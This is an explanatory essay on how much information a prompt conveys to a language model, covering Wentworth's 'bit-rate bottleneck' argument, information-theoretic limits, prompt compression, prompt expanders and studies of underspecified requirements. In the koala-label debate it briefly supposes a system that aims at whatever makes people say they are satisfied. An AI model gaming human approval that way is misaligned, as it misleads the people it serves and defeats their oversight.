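# How much a prompt can tell a language model, and whether prompts can be written automatically from short specifications

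## What a prompt does, and the argument that it carries too little

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next token, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might follow. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs. The model's weights hold what it retains from training, and they are the billions of numbers it uses to compute those probabilities.

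A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. In a chat product, the user types some of it and the developer supplies the rest as a system prompt, which precedes every conversation and might set the tone, describe the product or rule out certain subjects. A prompt affects the model's output without changing its weights, and it can do so only because the probabilities depend on the text so far. In fine-tuning, a developer changes the weights by training the model further, typically on a smaller and more specific set of texts, and the effect persists across conversations. Anyone who can write can try a prompt in a minute, whereas fine-tuning takes data, computing time and some skill.

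A bit is the amount of information someone gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Three such answers can identify one item among eight, and twenty can identify one among about a million. An answer carries less than a bit if the recipient already expected it, and more if it was surprising. If a model would reply in English 99 times out of 100 without any instruction, telling it to "answer in English" conveys about a seventieth of a bit. If it would reply in Welsh once in a million times, the equally short "answer in Welsh" conveys about twenty bits. The length of a prompt is therefore a poor measure of how much information it carries, and a one-line request can achieve a lot when the model is already likely to do what the writer wants.

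The bit-rate bottleneck is the claim that people can't give a model enough information about what they want, or can't give it quickly enough, to determine its behaviour. The early version of the argument was about translation and did not count bits.

### A model that can do the task and does not

In 2020 John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), made the argument about GPT-3, which OpenAI had just released. GPT-3 continued text and had not been trained to follow instructions. To get it to do a task, people designed an opening that it would most likely continue by doing the task, which Rohin Shah described as "prompt programming" in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152*.

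Wentworth's example was addition. GPT-3 could add small numbers, but it often failed to answer when the prompt was just a sum. It did much better with few-shot prompting, where the prompt lists a few solved sums before the unsolved one. Wentworth thought this a primitive way to tell a machine what one wants. He reasoned that because GPT-3 is trained to mimic human writing, a good prompt is one that, in real human writing, would probably be followed by what the person wants. If the output disappoints, either the model predicts human writing badly or the prompt is the beginning of the wrong sort of document. He called the first a problem of capability, which a better predictor would fix, and the second a problem of alignment.

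He granted that capability was still the tighter limit in 2020. No prompt got GPT-3 to do long addition. But more data and larger models were known to raise capability, while there was hardly any research on writing prompts. He expected investment in prompt design as soon as better prompts had commercial value, and he expected the resulting tricks to be ad hoc at first.

Wentworth also expected the difficulty to grow as models improved. For example, most human writing that claims to contain a working design for a cheap fusion generator is by cranks, so a model that imitated human writing more accurately would respond to a request for such a design by imitating the cranks more accurately. As a way round this, he suggested writing sections that correctly explain an electric motor, a radio antenna and a water pump, then adding a heading for the fusion generator and letting the model fill in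 the rest. He thought this might work, or might produce science-fiction technobabble. The result depends on what people usually write under such headings, and the person writing the prompt can influence it only through the choice of opening text.

One commenter asked whether GPT-3 had any internal model of addition. Wentworth replied with a weaker claim, that it handled one- and two-digit sums well enough to have some grasp of what people meant. The doubt matters because "can but does not" needs evidence that the ability was there before the prompt. The next year, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) provided some evidence. It reported that prompts with no examples could significantly outperform few-shot prompts on GPT-3, and concluded that in such cases the examples serve to locate a task the model has already learned. Because a prompt without examples cannot teach a task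 by example, the result supports Wentworth's view that the model has abilities it does not show. It also suggests that the bottleneck may be less serious than it sounds, since a few well-chosen words may be enough to pick out one task among those the model already performs. The same paper proposed a "metaprompt", which leads the model to write its own prompts and is an early relative of the expander, a model or program that turns a short specification into a longer prompt.

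Wentworth had made the general case earlier, in *Alignment as Translation*. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter is roughly that as AI systems come closer to knowing everything, good interfaces for specifying what they should do become the scarce resource, and the main obstacle is that the user's concepts may not match the system's. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* treats AI alignment as an interface problem, like the controls of a badly designed refrigerator or the dealings between departments of a company. Wentworth considered having the AI do the translating and thought this would probably happen in the end, but he objected that someone must first explain to the AI how to translate, and that explanation needs translating too.

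This objection applies to every expander, though only mildly in ordinary prompt-writing. An expander's output is prose in the user's own language, which the user can read and correct. But correcting it takes time and depends on the user noticing what is wrong.

### The first replies

One reader of Wentworth's argument quoted Nick Cammarata, then a researcher at OpenAI, who held that people should program these models by manipulating their hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, and that prompts were a stand-in until they could. The reader guessed that within about a year OpenAI would find a much better way to access what GPT-3 had learned. Another participant expected a range of interfaces, from fine-tuning at one end to prompts at the other, with "intermediary models" in between. These would take a person's prompt in a particular area and return a more useful prompt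 for a second model, which is an early description of an expander. The same participant noted that a new model has different hidden layers, so the work of manipulating them starts again with each release, while a prompt in plain language has a fair chance of still working.

In January 2022, OpenAI produced an instruction-following version of GPT-3. Fortune (2022) described it as work on an alignment problem that the company already had with its only commercial product. OpenAI had trained the model further towards outputs that human raters liked, and said this could be thought of as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts alone. That explanation is close to Wentworth's diagnosis. The fix came through fine-tuning, later than the reader had guessed, and people still wrote prompts, but they could now ask for what they wanted instead of faking the first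 half of a document. Wentworth's account of a good prompt, which is based on what human writing would contain, fits such models less well than it fitted GPT-3, but his broader point about specification does not depend on that account.

John Maxwell also disagreed, but because he saw nothing new in the problem. A system that first learns from a large amount of unlabelled data and then learns a task from a few labelled examples is doing semi-supervised learning, which already had a very large literature. He considered GPT-3's restriction to text completion a detail of the programming interface. He thought OpenAI could build an interface that accepts pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input, collect feedback from users on many problems, and get better results than people were getting by fiddling with prompts. He thought a few months of engineering might be enough.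 He also objected to the vocabulary because he feared that "the alignment problem" would come to mean any gap between the system one has and the system one wants.

The more modest of Wentworth's two answers was that programming by example is a bad interface. Wentworth argued that good tools already existed for problems people can easily express as input-output pairs, and that the interesting problems were the ones they can't. For example, if someone sends three old documents to convey a house style, the documents also contain many accidental features, and nothing in them marks which features belong to the style.

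His ambitious answer was that examples point to a proxy. The two of them debated the case of a model trained on photographs that people have labelled "koala". The labels record what the labellers did, including their mistakes, so a model with enough data and computing power would predict them best by modelling the whole process that produced them, and that process is different from being a koala. The same gap would be dangerous with human values, because a system could aim at whatever leads people to say they are satisfied. Wentworth said more examples of the same kind would not help, because the data may already determine what the person is asking for, and the person is asking for the wrong thing. Another commenter, dxu, applied the point to language, arguing that moral philosophers use the phrase "human values" in confused and inconsistent ways, so a model trained on their writing has no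 fixed concept to attach to the phrase.

Maxwell replied that transfer learning works well in practice. In transfer learning, a model trained on one task learns a related one from little data, as when a network trained on other animals learns to recognize koalas. He thought that learning human values might be harder, but only by degree. If several theories fit the examples, he would use active learning, in which the system finds cases where the theories give different answers and asks the person about them. Wentworth answered that this treats the examples as ambiguous, while he was objecting that they might be unambiguous and wrong.

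This dispute matters less to someone writing a prompt for an existing model than the heat of the exchange suggests. Wentworth said later in the argument that he was thinking mainly of very powerful future systems, that many of Maxwell's proposals might work on weak ones, and that he had not kept the two cases separate. In everyday prompts, the ambiguity Maxwell described is a more common problem than proxies. For example, a request for "a summary for the board" leaves open the length, how to treat bad news and whether to recommend anything, but a question or two would settle these. Proxies do cause small problems, as when someone supplies examples they once approved in a hurry and the model reproduces the flaws.

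### Whether a README is enough

The most relevant part of the dispute concerned software. A README is a file that tells newcomers what a project does and how to run it. Maxwell observed that a system that could predict a project's code from its README would automate most software development, and that a collection of READMEs paired with their code comes close to capturing "do what I mean". A README is in effect a short specification, so he was claiming that short specifications can suffice if the model has seen enough examples of what they lead to.

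Wentworth asked his readers to imagine giving a programmer the README of a random project and asking for code that matches it, with no further contact. This is a step of the waterfall method, in which one person writes a specification and another implements it in one go. Developers generally agree that this works very badly, even though "I give you a spec, you give me code" sounds like a good interface.

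Maxwell thought the comparison was unfair. He said waterfall fails because programmers are slow and expensive, and because the people who hire them do not know exactly what they want until they see an early version. If a finished version costs nothing, they can test that instead, change the README and run the generator again. Wentworth did not address this point in his next reply.

This is a good point, and it changes the bottleneck, because a specification that will be corrected twenty times need not be complete on the first attempt. Each look at a result gives the person a chance to supply something they would never have thought to write down. But regeneration helps only with faults that the person sees, and Wentworth had already argued in the discussion of *Alignment as Translation* that the worst faults are the ones people miss. Shah had proposed there that one could try a system, see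 whether it did what one wanted, and improve it in rounds, removing 95 per cent of the risk and then 99. Wentworth answered with the example of using a dictionary that is 95 per cent accurate to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help with translation. Asking how the friend would say something is nearly the same as asking how one ought to say it oneself. The two questions get nearly the same answers except in rare cases where the difference matters, and testing turns up few of those.

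He added that, in his experience of automation in industry, most of the value lies in those rare cases. Shah had the same experience but still expected the rounds of improvement to reach them. He admitted that he had no good argument for this, and neither man had measurements. The disagreement is about how errors are distributed over inputs. One can check this for a particular prompt by running it many times, since a single good result does not settle it.

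### The limit as programmers describe it in 2026

By 2026 the README experiment had become a daily routine, and programmers were restating the old argument from experience. One of them, who writes specialised data-structure software for bioinformatics, used AI every day and found that it sped up coding considerably, but by far less than the tenfold gain others reported. Most of the time went into explaining the task to the model. Programmers who work this way describe problems and leave the model to solve them, so they can produce software only as fast as they can specify the problems.

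The same programmer attributed the difficulty to having to synchronize the state of two minds, or of a mind and a machine. Programmers have a lot of context in their heads about how the code should look, most of it not stored in words, and they discover some of their preferences only when the model violates them. Yet the programmer was sure that for any reasonable program, there is some context and a short series of prompts that would produce it. On this view, the right prompt can be short but is hard to find. For the most exacting work, the programmer found that using the model usually slowed things down.

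A second programmer reported needing about five paragraphs to describe one small but subtle change, then having to read the model's plan and clear up what was still unclear. Had the programmer simply written the code, they would have settled these details without noticing. Another correspondent tried to avoid writing by uploading photographs of a room and telling the model to infer the owner's intentions from them. Each photograph came to about 1,000 tokens, so ten of them gave the model some 10,000 tokens in under two minutes. The arithmetic is right, but most of those tokens describe furniture, and for most requests they surely do very little to narrow down the behaviour the person wants.

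In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ted Johnson, co-founder of JoinIn AI, distinguishes between the channel that carries an intent (such as a keyboard), the range of meaning an interface permits, and the rules of the exchange. Improving one does not automatically improve the others. Photographs, for example, widen the channel but don't help with a preference that their owner has never noticed. Also, not everyone writes as well as the programmers. UX Tigers, a usability site, calls the need to write detailed prompts an "articulation barrier" and points out that about half the population of rich countries such as the United States and Germany counts as low-literacy. The figure comes from studies of reading, because the site found no large international studies of writing, so it is at best a rough indication of how many people would struggle to write a full prompt.

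In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani argues that the limit is the attention of the person supervising several AI agents at once, rather than specification. He advises having the agents prove the routine 80 per cent of their work, with a passing test or a screenshot, and saving human judgement for the rest. If he is right, an expander that turns two lines into two pages may save that person some writing but give them more to read.

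An expander therefore raises three questions. How much must a person say, given what the model would do correctly without being told? Where can the added detail come from, when the person did not write it and may not know it? Does the model follow that detail once it is in the prompt?

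## Estimating how much a prompt has to say

How much a person must say depends on how many things they might have wanted and how evenly the probability is spread among them. Entropy accounts for both. It is the average number of bits needed to identify the true possibility, calculated as the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities p of all the possibilities. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of the eight has a probability of 93 per cent and the rest have 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to a little over half a bit, because the obvious guess is usually right.

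Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. If a user might want any of eight tasks and the prompt rules out four of them, the mutual information between task and prompt is 1 bit. If the user would write the same prompt for any of the tasks, it is zero. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any permitted encoding of the message can achieve. With prompts, the encodings are the ways people might word their requests, and a careless wording conveys less than the capacity.

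### An error floor that scaling does not remove

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, use these quantities to turn the bit-rate bottleneck into a theorem. They treat prompting as a chain in which a user with a task in mind writes a prompt, the system converts the prompt into an internal version, and a solver works from that version alone. The conversion may lose information through truncation, summarising or safety rules. They divide the process this way to track where information about the task is lost, and do not claim that real models have separate parts of this kind.

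The theorem concerns K equally likely tasks that differ enough for no single response to suit two of them. B is an upper limit on the information about the task that reaches the solver, α is the probability that a user's task belongs to this family, and δ is the least it costs, on average, to treat two of the tasks alike. The user's average loss is then at least

αδ × [1 − (B + log 2) / log K],

or zero if the bracket is negative. The proof treats the solver as guessing which task the user meant. A standard result called Fano's inequality gives a minimum rate of wrong guesses for anyone with too little information, and wrong guesses cost at least δ. With 1,024 tasks, for example, log K is 10 bits. If only 5 bits get through, the solver confuses tasks at least 40 per cent of the time. More training data or a larger solver changes nothing in the formula as long as B stays the same.

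In Mguni and colleagues' worked example, a patient's pain is a number θ between 0 and 1. The right strength of treatment is centred on θ, with a spread σ for biological variation. The patient reports pain on a ten-point scale, so each answer covers an interval 0.1 wide, and a model that receives a "7" can do no better than aim at the midpoint, 0.65. They measure the loss by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two bell curves of equal spread, this is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The average squared distance from the midpoint of an interval of width 0.1 is 0.1²/12, or 1/1,200. Dividing by 2σ² gives 1/(2400σ²), and no model can have a lower average loss.

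Whether that floor matters depends on σ. If σ is 0.1, meaning that patients with identical pain need quite different treatment, the floor is about 0.04. If σ is 0.01, it is about 4.2. A hundred-point scale would divide either figure by a hundred. The loss therefore comes more from the questionnaire than from language, since a patient who can tell the difference can write "between six and seven, closer to seven".

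The same paper derives another lower bound on the loss from limits on what the system may output. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, and a cautious policy caps its estimate at 0.5. If the correct estimate is 0.8, the best permitted answer is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.19 even if the model has identified the task correctly. In general, if the cap causes a loss of at least ε in at least a fraction β of cases, the average loss is at least βε. A fuller description of the task does not reduce this loss. But the cap in the example can depend on context, such as missing clinical evidence, so a prompt that supplies the evidence might change which answers the policy allows.

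### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's implications depend on the value of B, which it does not give for any real prompt. Mguni and colleagues stress that B is the task information that survives the whole process, and that a longer context does not automatically raise it. The raw capacity of text is large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a prompt of 100 tokens could in principle pick out one task among 2 to the power of 1,660. Real prompts carry far less, because most strings of tokens are gibberish and the model has to understand the rest. Still, if B is small in practice, the likely reason is that the user left things out or the model misinterpreted the prompt, rather than that English lacks the capacity.

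The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that all K tasks are equally likely. In practice, some are much more common than others. Most people who ask for a birthday message want it to be friendly, so a model that writes a friendly one by default is rarely wrong.

Larger models can still help with this problem under the theorem. A better model may lose less of the prompt on the way to the solver, which raises B towards the amount the prompt contains, but never beyond it. The formula also takes the exchange as fixed, while Mguni and colleagues name interaction and feedback as ways to get more task information through. Maxwell proposed doing this by correcting a README and running the generator again. The theorem establishes that when two people who want different things send the same message, a model that has only the message must fail at least one of them, but it doesn't establish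 that prompts in general are too narrow.

### Which limit binds in practice

People who complain that prompts carry too little may mean any of four limits: the size of the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), how fast a person types or speaks, what that person can put into words, and how much of a prompt the model follows.

The two mechanical limits are far apart. If a context window holds 150,000 words, someone typing 40 words a minute would need more than sixty hours to fill it, and someone speaking 150 words a minute would need almost seventeen. These are round numbers assumed only for scale, but even if they were several times too high or too low, the window would still be far larger than anything a person composes for a single request. It fills up when people attach documents or code, or when a conversation runs long.

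UW PLSE's *Being a Long Prompter*, an essay on a programming research group's blog, argues that the slower the medium, the more detail people leave out, often because typing details they have already thought of is too slow. It ranks handwriting as the slowest medium, followed by typing and then voice. The author therefore dictates, and includes one unedited request for a new feature in software that finds subtitles in video. The request is more than 600 words long, which would take about a quarter of an hour to type at the assumed speed and under five minutes to say.

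The transcript is good evidence that dictation helps, but only up to a point. The programmer explains how the feature should change the first and last steps of a long process, then admits to not remembering the steps in between and tells the agent to work them out from the code. Speaking faster would not have supplied those steps. The essay distinguishes details that people were too lazy to write from details they did not realise they cared about, and dictation helps only with the first kind. For the second, the author has the agent write an engineering guide, usually of 500 lines or more, and revises it until it fits before any coding starts.

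For most requests, then, the main limit is probably what the person can put into words, which includes what they notice they want. Typing speed matters when someone has a long and definite list in mind. This judgement rests on rough arithmetic and the testimony of programmers, who have more practice than most people at writing specifications. With an expander, a person can produce a long prompt with little effort, so how much of the prompt the model follows becomes more important.

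### Short prompts, long prompts and long answers

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens, unlike soft prompts, which are strings of adjustable numbers fed straight into the model. It proves that for a fixed model, if a prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, the prompt has less and less effect on the average loss per token as answers get longer. This happens because the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text before each new token. There are also fewer short prompts than long answers, so some long answers have no short prompt that reliably produces them.

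The theorem is less of a problem for short specifications than it sounds. The loss is averaged over the tokens of a given answer, and each token is scored with the correct earlier tokens already in place. For example, an instruction to answer in Welsh is worth about 20 bits. Once the answer contains a few Welsh words, the model continues in Welsh without the instruction, so over a correct answer of a thousand tokens the instruction saves only 0.02 bits per token. Despite this tiny saving, the instruction can determine whether the user gets an answer in Welsh at all. The theorem is more relevant to a long proof, where the model needs new help at many points.

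Very long prompts cause a different problem. Yu and colleagues show that when the prompt is far longer than the answer, the user's question becomes such a small part of the input that the model gives nearly the same answer, with nearly the same probability, to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". They prove that a prompt whose length stays in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, but only for particular models they construct.

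They also tested four models on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The table shows how many each model solved on the first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| One general sentence asking for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A hint for the problem at hand | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
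| All 90 hints together | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The hints explain most of this. Yu and colleagues made each one by condensing the problem's answer to its core idea, at about a tenth of the length. The prompts in the third row scored highest because they contained part of the solution, so the experiment doesn't show how well a prompt of that length would do if its writer didn't know the answer. The last row shows that a longer prompt can hurt performance, since the models sometimes use a method meant for another problem even though the right hint is present. The effect is far from the theoretical extreme, though, because a single prompt still led GPT-OSS-120B to 77 correct answers. The first two rows also tie exactly when each model gets ten attempts, which is odd for systems whose output is partly random, and somebody should repeat the test.

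Length also affects how far anyone can trust a prompt that did well on a sample. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of test examples must grow in proportion to the prompt's length if success on the sample is to carry over to new cases for every model and every kind of data. Taken literally, their formula requires about 940,000 examples to be 95 per cent sure that a 100-token prompt's success rate on the sample is within ten percentage points of its true rate, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, including whichever one did best on the sample. If someone fixes the prompt before looking at the examples, a standard bound requires about 185. This difference matters most for prompt optimisers, which try many prompts on the same examples and keep the best one.

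The same work proves that finding the best prompt of bounded length is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This result concerns the worst case, so a search may still find a good prompt for a particular job.

### What shared knowledge saves

A message only has to contain what its reader would not have assumed. A regular customer can ask a barber for "the usual", but a stranger needs several sentences to get the same haircut. In the terms used above, the relevant entropy is what remains after the reader has used everything they already know.

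Suppose a user's wish consists of 20 yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a report should name its sources or mention last year's losses, and the user states 4 of them. If each of the other 16 were a coin toss for the model, 16 bits would be missing and the chance of getting all of them right would be 1 in 65,536. Suppose instead that the model's default matches the user's wish with probability 0.9 on each, independently of the rest. The entropy of a single 90:10 question is 0.47 bits, so only about 7.5 bits are missing, and the model's general knowledge has supplied the other 8.5, more than half of what the user left unstated.

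But a model that gets each of the 16 requirements right 90 per cent of the time has only about a 19 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 16) of getting them all right. On average, it gets 1.6 wrong. If the user states 8 more requirements, the chance of a flawless result rises to 43 per cent. To reach 90 per cent without stating any more, the user would need a model whose defaults are right 99.3 per cent of the time.

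Both the 0.9 and independence are assumptions made for the sake of the arithmetic. Wishes are usually related: someone who wants a formal tone probably also wants full sentences and no jokes. In the extreme case where the defaults are either all right or all wrong together, less than half a bit of uncertainty remains and the chance of a perfect result is 90 per cent. One well-chosen phrase, such as "for the auditors", can settle many related wishes at once, which is a good reason to say who the reader is before listing rules. The essay from UW PLSE recommends background information for a similar reason, because it can help with requirements the writer has not yet thought of.

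### How short a prompt could be

Researchers who work on prompt compression start with a long prompt and study how much they can delete before the model's answers get worse. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, deals with this kind of tradeoff between how much one keeps (the rate) and how much worse the result gets (the distortion). *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) defines the rate-distortion function in the usual way, as the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a chosen tolerance.

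Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, apply the idea to a model that the compressor cannot alter. Their rate is the length of the shortened prompt divided by the length of the original, and their distortion measures how far the model's answers to the shortened prompt are from the correct ones. For each rate, they look for the lowest distortion any compressor could reach. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are sums of the unknowns with fixed weights. It is too large to solve directly, but they found an equivalent form that a simple geometric procedure solves exactly.

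They could then compare existing methods with the best possible one, using artificial prompts made of two symbols, and most fell far short. Knowing the question in advance helped a great deal. They illustrate this with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. A compressor that doesn't know what the user will ask has to keep what the passage says about times, wisdom, seasons and despair, but one that knows the question is "How were the times?" can keep only "best worst". Their own method, which uses the question and varies how much it keeps, was the only one to beat the best possible compressor that works without the question. Tests on a small set of ordinary text supported these findings. This is discouraging for a system prompt, since its author writes before any user has asked anything and has to provide for all of them.

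*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) extends the approach and derives a lower bound on the length of a summary for a given average distortion. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) cites earlier results in which a compressor shortened prompts by up to twenty times while models kept over 90 per cent of their performance. Prompts that shrink so far must have contained a lot of padding or material that the model could fill in itself, and an expanded prompt can be long for the same reasons.

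Deleting whatever a model finds predictable is still risky. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) distinguishes how predictable a token is from how much the task needs it. In "the total must not exceed the budget", the word "not" is easy to guess, but a compressor that deletes it reverses the instruction. None of these results shows how to write a short prompt from scratch, because a compressor always starts with the full text, which someone with only a short specification doesn't have.

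### What an expander can add

If an expander has only the short specification, the data-processing inequality strictly limits what the expansion can achieve. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) states the inequality as the principle that processing a signal cannot increase the information in it.

A user with wishes W writes a short specification S, which an expander turns into a longer prompt E. The expander receives no other information about this user, so W can affect E only through S. Someone who has S therefore learns nothing more about W by reading E, and someone who has only E cannot know more about W than someone who has both. So the mutual information between W and E is at most that between W and S, however capable the expander is and even if it makes random choices.

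Suppose two people send the same five words but want different things. The expander cannot tell them apart, so on average it writes them the same prompts. It may know a great deal about what people usually want, but that knowledge is the same whoever is asking. In the example with 20 requirements, an expander whose guesses are no better than the model's defaults can write out all 16 missing requirements in confident prose. The prompt then looks complete, but the 7.5 bits of uncertainty remain, and the chance of a perfect result is still 19 per cent.

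Expansion can still improve the output, because the inequality limits what an ideal reader could learn from the prompt, and the target model is not an ideal reader. A model that answers immediately may overlook something that it would have got right if asked directly. If an expander first works out the implications of the request and guesses each of the 16 requirements correctly with probability 0.95, and the target model follows the expanded prompt, the chance of a perfect result rises from 19 to 44 per cent. The improvement comes from better guesses based on the same short specification, not from new information from the user.

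Turgeman and Tirer prove something similar for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. An ideal classifier gains nothing from having its data processed beforehand, but they construct a processing step that reduces errors for a practical classifier that has learned from a limited number of examples. The step removes variation unrelated to the categories. When each category has the same number of examples, the step lowers their approximate error rate for every finite number of examples. This is only an analogy for prompting, since their step removes material and an expander adds it, but it shows that preparation can help despite the inequality.

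An expander can also read the user's earlier documents, past conversations or existing code. The limit then becomes what the specification and those sources together reveal about the user's wishes, which may be far more than the specification reveals alone. The programmer with the subtitle software relied on this by having the agent read the steps they could not remember. The sources have to be relevant to what the user wants now, and old reports show what the user used to accept, which may be different.

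Alternatively, the expander can show its guesses and let the user correct them, which adds information only the user has. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) uses a template that requires the model to state, for every rewritten request, whether it added anything. The model must list any additions as assumptions about the user's goals, each rated for importance and plausibility. A user can check this list much faster than a page of fluent instructions where the guesses are unmarked.

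*Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a system that takes a statement of what the user wants and drafts seven other dimensions for the user to review, including why, for whom, how much and in what tone. The system instructs the model to act as a business analyst and project manager, which the paper acknowledges may bias its guesses towards business. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) reports a user study of the same kind of expansion, in which 82 per cent of users found that at most two dimensions needed adjusting. This is encouraging, but those users may still have found two of the seven dimensions wrong, and the figure doesn't account for mistakes that users failed to notice.

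*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) argues that automatic rewriting can rephrase, expand and reorder a request but cannot supply a constraint the user never stated. It describes a system that fills the gap by inference as "hallucinating requirements", which is too harsh when the inference is safe, as it would be for most of the 16 defaults. The researchers' own system questions the user before it writes the prompt. In a trial with four people, the prompts covered 91 per cent of the elements the researchers looked for, up from 42 per cent, and everyone got a satisfactory answer from the model in a single turn. The trial justifies a proper study but little more, because it had only four participants and its checklist came from the researchers' own framework.

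Answering questions takes the user time, so it matters which ones a system asks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) estimates the user's hidden intent from the dialogue twice, with and without the answer to a clarifying question. The difference between the two estimates indicates how informative the answer was. In the 20-requirement example, a question about one requirement with a 90 per cent default yields 0.47 bits on average, because the answer is usually the expected one. If the system instead shows seven of its guesses and asks whether they are all correct, the chance of a yes is 48 per cent and the answer yields almost one bit, provided the user reads all seven.

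## Recovering what a short request leaves out

The example with 20 requirements assumed that a model's default matches the user's wish nine times in ten. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They study underspecification, in which a prompt omits requirements that matter, so several incompatible behaviours all fit it. Their main example is a travel adviser whose prompt sets a friendly tone and forbids bookings but doesn't mention visas. A model could follow that prompt and plan a week in China without mentioning visas, and the traveller could be refused entry.

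### What models guess correctly

The study covers three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Yang and colleagues collected candidate requirements for each task from published prompts, a model's list of likely failures and a model's analysis of errors in sample outputs. They kept those that at least one of three annotators thought important, which left 20 per task. For each requirement they built a validator that decides whether an output meets it. The validator is either a short program or a checking procedure that a second model carries out. A person reviewed 1,095 of these decisions and agreed with 95.6 per cent of them on average.

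Each test prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. The selection rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts, which allowed a comparison of how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini (an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers) and Llama-3.3-70B (an open model from Meta).

Leaving a requirement out of a prompt lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6 per cent on average, and by 93.1 per cent in the worst case. Yet in 41.1 per cent of cases, outputs met the unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The models did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and reached that standard in 70.7 per cent of cases. They reached it in only 22.9 per cent of cases for conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs, such as a warning about bad weather on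 the travel dates. For requirements that came from published prompts, the figure was 65.2 per cent, so developers had used much of their text to request things the models would have done anyway.

Correct guesses were also easily lost when the prompt or the model changed. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. Yang and colleagues also compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama's 70B model. After an update, performance fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the figure for stated ones. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce product descriptions that a reader could skim. A developer who had left out "make it easy to skim" because the old version always did so would have had no reason to check for this.

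All these models are now old. Yang and colleagues later added health advice and lesson planning, and the pattern held on those tasks and on the somewhat newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, and two smaller systems on a different task, deep research, in which an agent searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. The researchers removed one kind of detail at a time from complete research questions and scored each report against what the complete question had asked for. Removing the scope (such as the period or country) or replacing technical terms with vague ones lowered the scores significantly in most comparisons. Removing preferences about the answer mattered less. The citations that the researchers could check supported the claims about as well as before, so checking the sources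 would not show a reader that the report had answered a different question.

### Why stating everything is not the answer

Listing all 20 requirements in the prompt would supply what a short request leaves out, but models meet requirements less often when a prompt contains many of them. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama. Some of the loss comes from conflicts between requirements. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner can follow makes a model less likely to describe error handling. About 11 per cent of the pairs conflicted in this way, but models also met some requirements less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o, for example, became 81.3 per cent less likely to use analogies and examples.

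Yang and colleagues tried to repair the 19-requirement prompts with prompt optimisers. They tested OpenAI's tool, which rewrites a prompt once without running it, and COPRO, which tries several versions and has a model rate the outputs from 1 to 10. They also built two optimisers. COPRO-R replaces the general rating with the validators' results for all 20 requirements. The other, a Bayesian optimiser, tries including different combinations of requirements in the prompt and uses earlier results to choose the next combination. The table gives the average percentage of requirements that Llama-3.3-70B met.

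| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 19 requirements | 75.4 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4 | 79.8 | 84.5 |
| COPRO | 80.4 | 78.5 | 86.8 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2 | 81.1 | 91.3 |
| Bayesian | 77.3 | 81.0 | 92.2 |

The two new optimisers gained 4.8 percentage points on average, though less than one point on travel advice. The Bayesian one also shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent, mostly by dropping requirements that the model already met. COPRO-R's advantage over ordinary COPRO is less impressive given its cost, because checking every requirement is expensive. When the researchers gave ordinary COPRO the same budget on code explanation, enough for 60 attempts instead of nine, it came within 0.2 per cent of COPRO-R. The new methods can select which requirements to state and how to word them, but someone must first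 find the requirements and provide a validator for each.

### What people leave out

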